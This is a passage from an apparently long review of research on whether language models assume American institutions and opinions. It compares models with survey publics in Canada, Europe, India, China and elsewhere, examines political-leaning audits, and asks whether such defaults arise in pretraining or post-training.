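Wang and Suresh recommend both remedies but note that repeated questions could be hardest on newcomers and international students, who may not know the right terms for the institutions they need, and that a survey of several countries' rules quickly becomes too long to read. They haven't tested whether a question or a label helps people notice that an answer is for the wrong country. A label also leaves the user without the local rule, as do the general answers that American-built models gave to about a third of the English topics. For example, a user in Lagos who learns only that most countries have tax deadlines still doesn't know when to file.

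Using the person's location avoids much of this, but location is only a clue. An American living in London may be asking about the US tax return she still has to file, and a Nigerian student in Manchester may want to know about voting at home. The language setting is a weaker clue to which government someone deals with. ChatGPT and Claude both offer "English (US)" as a primary English setting, as Nayeem and Rafiei point out, and someone in Auckland may have that setting only because they never changed it.

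## How model opinions compare with public opinion in English-speaking countries

A model that assumes American institutions does not necessarily express American opinions. Researchers usually give a model questions from an international survey and compare its answers with those of people in each country. In most comparisons, the models' answers are closer to public opinion in Western countries than elsewhere, but studies differ on whether they are closest to American opinion. The results depend largely on which countries and questions the researchers choose, and on whether they ask for the model's own view or its estimate of what people think.

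### The first worldwide comparison

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 2,203 came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and 353 from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in more than 100 countries since 1981. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, put the questions to one of the company's models. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it.

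Call the model's probabilities P and the country's shares Q. Averaging the two for each option gives a third distribution, M. The similarity is then

Similarity = 1 − √[ ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ]

KL(P‖M) is the sum of p × log₂(p / m) over all the options, where p and m are an option's probabilities in P and M. It grows as P differs more from M. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the Jensen-Shannon distance. The similarity is 1 when the model and the public have identical distributions, and 0 when they never choose the same option. A country's score is its average similarity over all the questions.

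One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If democracy is treated as the only other answer, the model's similarity score is about 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia. The model is therefore closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion, but it still greatly underrepresents the Americans who chose the economy.

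Across all questions, the model's answers were most similar to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. This pattern fits a Western outlook at least as well as an American one. It also comes from only one model, which is more than three years old. Sharing a language doesn't guarantee similar opinions. QOSHE's *The 3 AI Problem* (2025) describes a 2024 paper in which GPT's answers to the World Values Survey resembled those of English-speaking Protestant societies and differed from opinion in Nigeria and the Philippines, where English is also an official language.

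### Canadian answers from American models

Transformer Lab, a Toronto AI company, tried to distinguish between two of these similar publics, Canadians and Americans. McIntyre reports that it gave the ten World Values Survey questions on which the two differ most to versions of GPT, Claude Opus, Grok, Llama and the Chinese model Qwen. Each model answered as an American, as a Canadian, and with no assigned identity.

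The models' answers were closer to Canadian opinion more often than to American opinion. This tendency was strongest on confidence in government, the effects of immigration and national pride. Every model's answers were closer to American opinion on the importance of religion and on whether most people can be trusted.

The assigned identities generally moved answers in the expected direction. ChatGPT scored government corruption at 6.9 out of 10 when answering as an American and 3.6 as a Canadian, close to the real gap between the two publics. Even so, the models leaned Canadian overall. Without an assigned identity, Claude refused every question requiring a value judgement, while Grok answered almost all of them. Asaria, the company's co-founder, said that all the models tested "consistently lean toward Canadian bias", but for Claude the evidence comes entirely from answers given under an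 assigned identity.

Choosing the questions with the largest gaps made it easier to separate the two publics, but it left out the many questions on which Canadians and Americans agree, where a model might differ from both. Comparing only two countries also means that a model can be nearer to Canadians than to Americans and still be far from both. If Americans average 6 on a ten-point question and Canadians average 5, a model that answers 1 is nearer to the Canadians but still four points away from them. If the study had included Swedes and they averaged 3, the model would have been nearest to them. Asaria said the company may add other countries, including Australia and New Zealand.

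The three questions with the strongest Canadian lean also assume that the respondent has a country. To say how much they trust "the government", respondents must have a particular government in mind. A model with no assigned identity has no country, so its answer may depend on which government it assumes. A default country could therefore affect a model's apparent stance on such questions, as well as the facts it gives.

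### The kind of American a model resembles

The average Canadian may also hold much the same views as a particular group of Americans. In an invented example, Canadians average 6.5 out of 10 on a question about immigration. American graduates also average 6.5, but other Americans, who are twice as numerous, average 5.0, so the overall American average is 5.5. A model that answers 6.5 matches Canadians and American graduates equally well. If American graduates wrote a large share of the training text, the model could have learned an American opinion that happens to be average in Canada.

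The World Values Survey records respondents' education, so Transformer Lab could compare the models' answers with those of American graduates without new interviews. The most useful questions would be those on which American graduates and Canadians disagree. If the models' answers were closer to the graduates', the "Canadian" result would mostly reflect which Americans write online. American authorship would be a poor explanation for the result if the answers were closer to the Canadians'.

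The Economist has compared models with groups of American voters, though not with Canadians. The blog post *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) quotes its article at length. The magazine gave 25 models questions from the Voter Survey, a regular poll of the American electorate, and adapted a method by the political scientist Lee Drutman to place the models on an economic and a social axis. All the models were far closer to Joe Biden's 2020 voters than to Donald Trump's. Grok was nearer the centre on economics but as liberal as the rest on social questions.

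Models' opinions resemble those of some Americans much more than others, and comparing them with the American average hides this. However, Biden voters are not the same group as graduates, and the test can't show whether Canadians would have been even closer to the models.

The Economist also gave the models World Values Survey questions that place people on two other axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" (economic security and safety) to "self-expression" (personal freedom). Western democracies tend towards the secular and self-expression ends, and most of the models went further in both directions than the countries did. Grok scored high on self-expression but was much more traditional. When a model lies beyond a whole group of countries, the nearest country is the most secular and individualistic one. Canada is further in that direction than the United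 States, so such a model would usually look more Canadian than American.

The religion result from Transformer Lab doesn't fully fit this pattern. Canadians are less religious than Americans, so a very secular model should have been closer to them than to Americans on that question too. This may be because the secular axis usually combines several subjects, including God, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. A model could score as secular overall and still rate religion as more important than Canadians do.

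### Education, income and country in Europe

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares models with individual people, which makes it possible to separate the effect of education from that of nationality. It uses answers from 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, including 1,684 in Britain and 2,017 in Ireland. The survey covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, answered each question 20 times in English, and the study used each model's most frequent answer.

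The score measures how close a person's answer to a question is to the model's. It equals 1 minus the distance between the two answers divided by the number of options. If someone chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, the score is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The table shows how the average score differs between groups.

| Groups compared | Closer to the models | Difference |
|---|---|---|
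| Sweden and Bulgaria | Sweden | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | Protestants | 0.051 |
| Households with the most and least comfortable finances | Most comfortable | 0.039 |
| Women and men | Women | 0.010 |

The largest gap, 0.09, equals about half a step on a five-point scale. People with more education and higher incomes were also closer to the models, as the Western-publics explanation predicts. But education and income don't account for the differences between countries, which were almost as large after Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample to have roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics.

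Nationality mattered more for some questions than for others. On the full set, which included climate change, gender equality and trust, a person's country explained 7% to 28% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. That was at least as much as all 15 personal characteristics combined. On 21 questions about personal values, such as the importance of being rich, creative or loyal to friends, country explained much less for most of the models. A study of abstract values may therefore find a model equally close to several countries whose people disagree about policy.

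Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.745, compared with 0.581 for GPT-5.5, but this may partly reflect its tendency to choose the middle of the scale. On a five-point scale, a person who chooses 1 is two steps from a model that chooses 3 but four steps from one that chooses 5. A model that favors the middle can therefore look representative without sharing anybody's opinion. Wightman and colleagues found that such tendencies did not explain the main differences between groups, though they may contribute to some of them.

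The comparison also leaves out eight questions because at least one model refused to answer them. Most of these were controversial or concerned particular institutions, the kinds of questions that most interest people who study politics. Because the survey doesn't cover the United States, it can't show whether the models are closer to British and Irish people than to Americans.

### The public a model imagines

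In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked a model to imagine a survey of ten random people on a topic and write their responses, rather than give its own view. Another model labelled each response as for or against, and a policy favoured by seven of the ten scored 0.7. The researchers then used a rank correlation to check whether the topics that were popular among the imagined people were also popular in each country. This correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

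One study tested three OpenAI models (from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o) and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 in English, Dutch, Danish and Portuguese. A model had an American bias if the people it imagined had opinions closer to those of Americans than to those of the publics whose native language it was using. All six models had this bias in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

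For English, this appears to contradict Transformer Lab, but the two studies gave models different tasks. A model told to invent ten random people may place them in the United States if the prompt names no country, which would be the same default found in the audits of institutions. The same model could describe a mostly American public and still give an answer nearer to the Canadian average when asked for its own view. The models and questions also differed, so only a study that put both kinds of question to the same models could confirm this explanation.

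The result for English is also fairly rough. It compares Americans with a combined English-speaking public, so it doesn't show how far a model's opinions are from those of the public in Britain, Australia or Ireland. The highest correlations between a model and a public were only about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95, so the models' simulated people were less like any real public than most of those publics were like one another. The models' answers also contradicted each other more across repeated prompts than those from samples of real respondents did. All the models tested are now old.

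### Chinese-built models and American opinion

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* compared ten Chinese-built and ten American-built models with the public in only two countries, China and the United States. The models rated 36 statements about morality and judged whether 19 kinds of behaviour, such as divorce and euthanasia, could be justified. All 20 models were closer to American respondents than to Chinese ones. On the 19 behaviours, the difference between the two publics was about ten times as large as the difference a model's country of origin made. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the gap only slightly.

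This is good evidence that a model from a Chinese developer won't necessarily give Chinese opinions. It is much weaker evidence that the opinions are American, because the study had no Canadian, British or Swedish respondents. The models differed most from the Chinese public on care for others, homosexuality, casual sex, the physical punishment of children and wrongly claiming state benefits. Canadians and Swedes are at least as accepting of homosexuality as Americans are, so the models might well have been closer to them than to Americans on that question.

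Han and Liu's results in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models* seem to conflict with other findings on the effect of language. They gave GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 World Values Survey questions in English and Chinese, and found that answers grouped by language more than by model. Both results can be true, because a change of language may shift all the models' answers in the same direction without making Chinese public opinion their closest match. Most of these studies used only English questions, so they could not detect such a shift.

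A developer's nationality is also a poor predictor of where its models fall on The Economist's map. Tunguz, in *Godless hippies AI models values*, points out that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are almost in the same place, though one comes from San Francisco and the other from Hangzhou. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash come from the same company but are at opposite ends of the axis from traditional to secular values. Because two models from one developer can differ that much, a single model can't represent "American AI" or "Chinese AI".

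### Left and right outside the United States

The Economist wrote that "in American terms" AI models are Democrats. Those terms reflect disputes between two American parties, and other countries have different political divisions. All the models except DeepSeek V3.2, for example, favoured affirmative action for women and minorities, a position typical of Democrats in the United States. India's constitution allows reserved places in education and government jobs for disadvantaged castes and tribes, and the two largest parties, the BJP and Congress, both support them. Support for these places would therefore do little to indicate which party an Indian voter preferred.

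An American who wants the government to pay for everyone's health care is on the left, while a British or Canadian voter can want this and support any of the main parties. If a test counts this view as left-wing, a model that accepts the British consensus will appear to take a side in British politics.

Sometimes the American standard is less visible because it comes from the judges. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a Washington Post test in which Claude Opus 4.8 gave a solely left-leaning answer in 43% of cases and presented both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave left-leaning ones more often. According to Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, an earlier study of older models by Dartmouth and Stanford researchers used a nationally representative sample of 10,000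 Americans. Such a sample can show how answers sound to Americans, but a British panel might hear no slant in an answer that Americans consider left-wing, or object to one that Americans regard as neutral.

The political centre also differs by country. *Forskare*, a Swedish news report (Karlgren, 2026), describes a test of six models by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology. Five of the six fell in the middle of Swedish politics, and the headline calls the chatbots supporters of Sweden's Centre Party. The same answers could easily count as left-wing in the United States and moderate in Sweden. But the Swedish and American tests used different questions, so the countries' different centres can't explain the whole contrast between the results.

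A questionnaire meant for use everywhere can also give misleading results. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) drew on the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that scores people on an economic axis and an axis from libertarian to authoritarian. GPT models scored as libertarian left in English and authoritarian left in Pakistani languages. In one case, the scoring wrongly counted a religious and cultural expression in an Urdu answer as support for violence. The paper names blasphemy, minority rights and federalism as the most contested issues in Pakistan, and two general axes can't show a model's position on each. A Pakistani who uses a chatbot in both English and Urdu may get answers with different political leanings, but some of the measured difference could come from the test.

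A model's voting advice can also differ from its own answers. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had a model recommend parties to German survey respondents. They compared its advice with a standard calculation that finds the party closest to a person's views, giving more weight to the issues the person cares about most. The model recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about 1.5 times as often as the calculation did, and it almost never recommended Die Linke, a left-wing party. Most respondents would still have ended up with a party closer to their views by following the advice. A reader of only the American tests would probably have expected errors in favour of the left.

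### Comparing models with local parties

The best way to avoid judging models by American standards is to use the disputes and parties of the country in question. Researchers in Denmark did this with candidate tests, the questionnaires that voters use to find politicians who agree with them. They took statements from the 2022 and 2026 tests and asked models including ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen to respond to them (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). They still reduced the answers to two general axes, but the statements came from Danish election campaigns. Broadcasters in Canada, Australia and New Zealand have run a similar questionnaire, Vote Compass, so comparable material exists for those countries.

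For Britain, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) extracts the positions of 15 parties from their 2024 manifestos and matches them to a set of policy questions. The parties include Labour, the Conservatives, Reform UK, the Scottish National Party, Sinn Féin and the Democratic Unionist Party. The last two disagree mainly about whether Northern Ireland should remain in the United Kingdom, which an American political scale does not measure.

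The same work tested whether models took the majority's side when they wrote statements of a group's consensus. GPT-4.1 Nano's statements failed to take that side on 56% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B's on 63%. Both are small models. A compromise that avoids taking a side may also count as a failure, so these figures don't show that the models opposed the majority more than half the time.

*Beyond Western Politics* (2025) tested which parties and leaders models associate with good and bad qualities in India and the United States. Biden, Obama and Kennedy received positive associations 93.0% of the time, compared with 6.2% for Trump, Nixon and Bush. In India, the governing BJP received both the most positive and the most negative associations. The paper suggests that the American results are more skewed because Western text dominates the training data.

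That may be right, but the choice of leaders probably contributed to the gap. Nixon resigned in disgrace, and historians generally rate Kennedy well above him, so some of the gap could reflect the reputations of these six presidents rather than a view of their parties. The Indian result may partly measure fame, since models generate more praise and criticism of a party that is constantly in the news. That result doesn't show which positions a model would favor on reserved places, farm prices or citizenship law.

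None of these party studies covers Australia, New Zealand or Nigeria. A method introduced in 2026, which replaces survey questions with motions from a national parliament, could be extended to some of these countries. A model votes for or against each motion, and the researchers calculate how often it agrees with each party. So far they have used it on Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish votes. The motions come from the country's own politics, and because the model is compared with the parties' recorded votes, nobody has to decide in advance which positions are left-wing.

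Comparisons with votes in Westminster-style parliaments would need some adjustments. British and Australian members almost always vote with their party, and the opposition routinely votes against many government bills. A party may also oppose a bill because it doesn't go far enough. If a model agreed with Labour on 70% of recent British votes, it might share Labour's politics, or it might tend to approve whatever a government proposes. Votes from before and after the change of government in July 2024 could distinguish the two. A model that shares Labour's politics should agree with Labour in both periods, while one that favours governments should agree with the Conservatives before the change.

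The method would be harder to use in India and Nigeria, whose parliaments pass most bills by voice vote, without recording how each party voted. Manifestos are one alternative, although Nigerian parties often differ more in their leaders and regional support than in their written programmes. Wightman and colleagues recommend regional surveys such as Afrobarometer, which regularly polls Nigerians about their government, economy and elections. Comparing a model's answers with theirs would at least test it on questions chosen for African countries.

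## Whether the assumptions come from pretraining or later training

On the corpus explanation, a model already favours American institutions when pretraining ends, while on the post-training explanation it learns to do so afterwards. Wang and Suresh think a company deploying a chatbot should care less about the source of this preference than about what the chatbot does. But the source affects how hard the preference is to correct, because developers can redo post-training for a small fraction of what pretraining costs.

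Researchers can look for the source of the assumptions by comparing a base model with its tuned version, or by changing the training text and testing the result. The second method gives better evidence of cause, but it is expensive, and most experiments so far have changed something other than the country the text came from.

### The same questions before and after tuning

Mor-Lan and colleagues tested about a dozen open models, in both base and tuned form, on the LocQA questions, whose answers depend on the country. Each prompt began with three solved examples, such as "What is 2+2?" and "What planet is closest to the Sun?", to show base models the format without suggesting a country.

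Tuning raised the American bias score, which excludes English, in every model family. The rise seems to come from tuned models listing more answers, since the models whose lists grew most also gained the most American bias (r = 0.95). Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that tuned models try to be inclusive but keep choosing the United States as the extra country. Their method can't fully establish this preference for the United States, because the judging model checked only for the American answer and the answers of countries that use the question's language. If a reply in Korean added the telephone codes for the United States and Japan, only the American code counted.

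For English speakers, the relevant score is Regional Bias, which can show whether a model favours the American answer over those of the other six countries. A score of 1 means a country gets an even share, and Mor-Lan and colleagues averaged how far the countries' scores were from 1 for each model. Tuning generally reduced this distance, so the imbalance was larger before raters had judged any answers. This favours the corpus explanation, because an imbalance that raters had created should have grown during tuning.

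Longer lists could also explain this result. Suppose a base model gives only the American answer to each of ten questions, and after tuning it gives the American, British and Australian answers to all ten. The American share of the matches falls from 100% to a third, although the American answer still appears in every reply. Tuning would have added other answers without removing the American default, which would fit Wang and Suresh's audit, where tuned models usually chose the United States once they had to give a single answer. But the link between longer lists and more even shares was fairly weak (r = 0.47) and could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

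The published figure is an average across eight languages, from Spanish with 20 countries to Korean with two, so English counts for only one eighth of it. The average distance could fall by 0.10 while the distance for English rose by 0.10, if the distances for the other seven languages fell by about 0.13 each. The measure also treats too many Australian answers the same as too many American ones. Anyone could calculate a separate figure for English, since the questions and the open models are public, though 44 questions is a small sample.

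### Varieties of English and national opinions

Ryan and colleagues made a similar comparison earlier, using nine 2023 models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. In one test, the models had to guess a secret word from the transcript of a game in which a player describes the word without using certain forbidden words. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian. Accuracy differed by about one percentage point between the three varieties of English before tuning, and by as much as 17.1 points afterward.

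Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example answers. In one version of Mistral, this stage raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American players, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. Preference tuning had a much smaller effect. If institutional defaults behave the same way, they depend more on the people or models that write the examples than on the raters who choose between answers.

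The base models' even scores may be misleading, though, because the models guessed correctly only about 5% to 8% of the time, which left little room for a gap to show. They may already have understood American English better but been unable to play the game.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models with public opinion, using 245 survey questions asked in all seven countries in the study. The table shows, in percentage points of similarity, how much closer Llama 2 was to American opinion than to opinion in three of the other countries.

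| Country | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Every base model was closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, and every tuned model was closer to American opinion. The base models probably did not absorb a Nigerian outlook from a corpus with so little Nigerian text. Base models often spread their probabilities fairly evenly over the options, so they may simply resemble whichever public is more divided. Tuning did not significantly change the difference between the models' distances from American and Australian opinion, so it may have made them more Western without making them more American.

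Ryan and colleagues found that a reward model's preferences among countries did not carry over to its chatbot. They had the reward model for the chatbot Starling score 181 possible answers to each of 554 Reddit questions, such as which country has the best flag. The reward model's ranking of countries was close to that of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll (a rank correlation of 0.93), but Starling itself ranked countries much as other models built on Mistral did.

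Later research also found supervised fine-tuning to be important. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) measured the spread of models' answers to the World Values Survey on a scale where the spread among real respondents is 1. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22, and every post-trained model scored below 1. In the Tülu family, supervised fine-tuning lowered the figure by 0.63 and preference tuning raised it by 0.05. A smaller spread limits how much a model's answers can differ between countries, but it doesn't mean that they move towards American ones.

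The direction of the change also varies by developer. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models put a culture's norms or a person's own preferences first. Tuning moved Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen towards personal preferences, and DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms. If post-training generally taught an American outlook, all four should have moved in the same direction.

### Political leaning at each stage

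Ceron and colleagues examined the training data of three open models whose corpora don't overlap (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). They took random samples of the English documents and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. For OLMo 3, they could also examine the post-training data.

| Data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
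|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3 example answers | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | Preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

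The post-training data contains less political material, but what it contains leans further left. Ceron and colleagues tested the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, grouped into eight policy areas such as welfare and migration. Each model responded to every statement 2,160 times, in varied wordings. For each area, the researchers compared each model's average position with the balance of supporting and opposing documents in its training data.

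The correlation between models' opinions and their training data averaged 0.88. For OLMo 3 it was about 0.92 in the base model, 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference tuning. The base model therefore had much the same pattern of opinions as the finished one. But each correlation is based on only eight policy areas. All six datasets also lean the same way in every area, so a model's opinions would correlate strongly with almost any of them, including datasets it wasn't trained on.

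*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) seems to find the opposite. It tested models on questions from an American election survey. The base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 scored near the political centre, except for Llama on the 2022 questions. They mixed liberal and conservative answers about as much as an ordinary voter does. All three tuned versions scored close to strong Democrats. Falcon comes from Abu Dhabi and Qwen from China, so American raters are unlikely to fully explain the shift, though both developers may have trained on answers from American models.

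The two findings are compatible, because correlation does not measure the size of a lean. A model that leaned a tenth as far as its training data in every policy area would correlate perfectly with that data and still be near the centre. Ceron and colleagues found weaker positions in the base models. Pretraining may therefore set the direction of a model's opinions, and post-training may strengthen them. The preference for American spelling that Nayeem and Rafiei measured in base models was also stronger after post-training.

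These findings concern stance, and the audit doesn't sort documents by country, but its list of common topics gives some idea of which issues the documents cover. Documents on both sides discussed the federal government and relations with China. Left-leaning ones also covered farming in California, and right-leaning ones covered gun laws, abortion and net neutrality. These are mostly American disputes, or disputes in their American form. The classifier may exaggerate the American focus. Ceron and colleagues chose it partly for its accuracy on articles from 94 American news sites, and it could be worse at recognizing partisan writing from Britain or India.

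### Adding text from one side or one country

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of similar size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing text, each from news sites and from Reddit. They then placed the models on the Political Compass, whose social and economic axes run from −10 to 10.

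Further training on left-wing or right-wing text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. The largest shift was in RoBERTa, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis after training on left-wing Reddit posts, but most other shifts were small. RoBERTa moved by an average of 1.60 on that axis after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after news. Using more text and more passes through it did not push the model to the extremes, which suggests that the original pretraining is hard to override.

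Because only the added text differed, this is good evidence that training text can change a model's stance. But the experiment only changed which side of American politics a model leaned towards, and didn't test whether it assumed an American political setting. Feng and colleagues describe their framing as US-centred, and Democrats and Republicans both assume in their posts that the country has a Congress and fifty states.

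In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. They trained a second version on unscripted articles from Chinese state-controlled media with the same topics and dates, and a third on a random sample of Chinese web pages. All three versions then went through the same English-language post-training.

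After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two collections had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it is, but the one trained on scripted news replied that "China is a democratic country". A small amount of text can therefore change a model's answer, and ordinary post-training doesn't necessarily undo the change.

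The effect was weaker in English and strongest in languages that share written characters with Chinese. Waight and colleagues expect influence to be greatest when a language is used mainly in one country, when it makes up little of the training data, and when its texts often repeat the same phrases. English meets neither of the first two conditions. But American and British writers share nearly all their vocabulary, so language does not prevent American text from affecting answers to British users.

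The third condition may apply more to institutions than to opinions. American newspapers disagree about how much tax people should pay, but they all call the tax agency the IRS. If repetition matters as much as Waight and colleagues think, a model trained on American text should learn to assume that the tax agency is the IRS more reliably than it learns a view on tax. Their experiment didn't test this, because it measured only how favourable the answers were to a government.

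Mukherjee and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news from Africa, America, Asia or Europe. Each model predicted new articles from its own continent better than the other models did. The European text is presumably mostly British and Irish, so the European and American models allow a rough transatlantic comparison. But predicting an article well doesn't show which country's institutions a model would assume when answering a question.

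They also trained models on news from all four continents, with and without a label giving each article's web address, country and continent. They then tested the models on pairs of questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", with a label naming a different country each time. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, adjusted its preferences correctly for both countries in 24.1% of pairs when pretrained with labels and 21.4% when pretrained without them. The gain is small, but it shows that a change to pretraining alone can affect which country's facts a model chooses.

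### Local developers and local English

India offers a natural test of post-training because Indian developers have adapted foreign models for Indian users. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for India with six general ones, partly on 94 survey questions that Indians and Americans answer differently. The Indian models' answers were no closer to Indian opinion than the general models' answers, and an average American's answers were closer than those of any Indian model. In some cases, training a model for India moved its answers further from Indian opinion.

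Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text written from an Indian perspective, especially in pretraining. Their result counts against the idea that a model takes on the outlook of whoever tunes it. But Indian developers, like others, may have tuned their models on answers from American models.

*DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026), a project by researchers in Britain and Australia, continued the pretraining of small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 18 varieties of English from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing. The researchers then tuned versions for Australian, Indian and Northern British English on ordinary example answers that a program had rewritten with each variety's grammar.

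Continued pretraining alone produced almost no dialect in the models' writing. The dialect appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that example answers largely determine the kind of English a chatbot writes. Excluding ties, human judges found the tuned Llama models' answers more dialectal than the ordinary version's in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English. The results can be awkward, as when one Northern British model wrote of advice that would "align with me core values".

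Painter and colleagues tested general ability, sentiment, sarcasm and dialect, but not which country the models assumed or what political positions they took. Their tuning data couldn't have changed the assumed country much, because the program altered its grammar but not its substance. An answer that sent the reader to the IRS would still do so in Indian English. The pretraining text is more likely to have changed it, because it includes broadcasts and court proceedings from many countries, but it has only about 20 million tokens, while a modern corpus has trillions. The researchers have released their models, so someone could easily test them on Wang and Suresh's 60 topics.

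### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on English text from different countries and then tested which country each model assumed. Such an experiment could train one model on American writing, another on British and a third on Indian, using the same model design, tokenizer and number of tokens. The three collections would also need the same mix of dates and source types, so that a difference in the results could not come from one collection containing more newspapers.

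Matching the subjects is harder, because American writers mostly discuss American politics. Collections that covered each country's politics equally would test whether the writers' nationality matters in itself. Keeping each collection's natural mix of subjects would test nationality and subject together, which is closer to how real corpora differ. Another version could change only the spelling of the American collection to British. If a model trained on it still assumed the IRS, American spelling could not be the cause.

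To separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, researchers could tune each base model twice, once with example answers and ratings from Americans and once with those from Britons. The table gives invented results for two extreme cases. Each figure is the percentage of answers that assume the United States when the question names no country.

| Pretraining text | Examples and ratings | If pretraining matters most | If post-training matters most |
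|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 70 | 70 |
| American | British | 65 | 20 |
| British | American | 15 | 60 |
| British | British | 10 | 10 |

The first and last rows are the same under both explanations, so an experiment that changed the text and the raters together could not show which one mattered. The middle rows distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would also need to test the base models, using solved examples as LocQA does, and record whether a tuned model names the country it assumes or asks the user.

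Mixing American and British text in different proportions would test the Bayesian account. As the American share grows, American answers should increase gradually at a temperature of 1, but jump if the model always picks the most likely country.

Researchers could also ask the same models for their positions on disputes in each country, such as reserved university places in India and private health insurance in the United States. A values survey would test the Western-publics explanation. If the American-trained and British-trained models named different tax offices but gave nearly the same answers about religion and trust, national text would explain their assumptions about institutions, and a shared Western outlook would explain their values.

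Waight and colleagues say that training many large models from scratch would cost too much, but a university could train small ones. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters in about five days on four graphics processors, so training three models for each of three countries would take about 45 days on the same machine. The repeats matter because two training runs on the same text can produce somewhat different models. But a model of that size may have learned too little about tax offices and courts for the test to work. When trained with labels, Mukherjee and colleagues' model adjusted correctly for both countries in only 7.8% of pairs.

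Continuing the pretraining of a larger model would be cheaper, but that model would already have learned from trillions of tokens of mostly American English. The result would show more about how easily new text can shift a default than about how the default arose. Training from scratch also requires enough text from each country. Mukherjee and colleagues grouped their news by continent because the amounts from individual countries were too uneven. If the comparison included a Nigerian model, the Nigerian collection would probably be the smallest, and the researchers would have to cut the others to its size.

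## What changes when the user writes British English or names a country

Anyone can change the spelling of a question and compare the answers, whereas training nine small models from scratch would take weeks. British spelling could affect an answer in two ways. It could suggest the user's country, so that the model answers a question about "labour law" with British or Australian rules. It could also have political associations of its own, so that the model gives two people in Leeds different opinions because one writes "labour" and the other writes "labor". Most of the relevant research is on dialects such as African American English, and very little is on British spelling.

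### How dialect affects judgements of a speaker

Since 1960, researchers have studied attitudes to language with the matched-guise technique. Listeners hear the same message in two languages or dialects and rate each speaker's character, without knowing that one person recorded both. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They inserted a tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says ... tends to be", then compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy" as the next word. In the stricter version, each tweet in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream") had a counterpart in standard American English with the same meaning. The prompts never mentioned race, so any difference came from the dialect.

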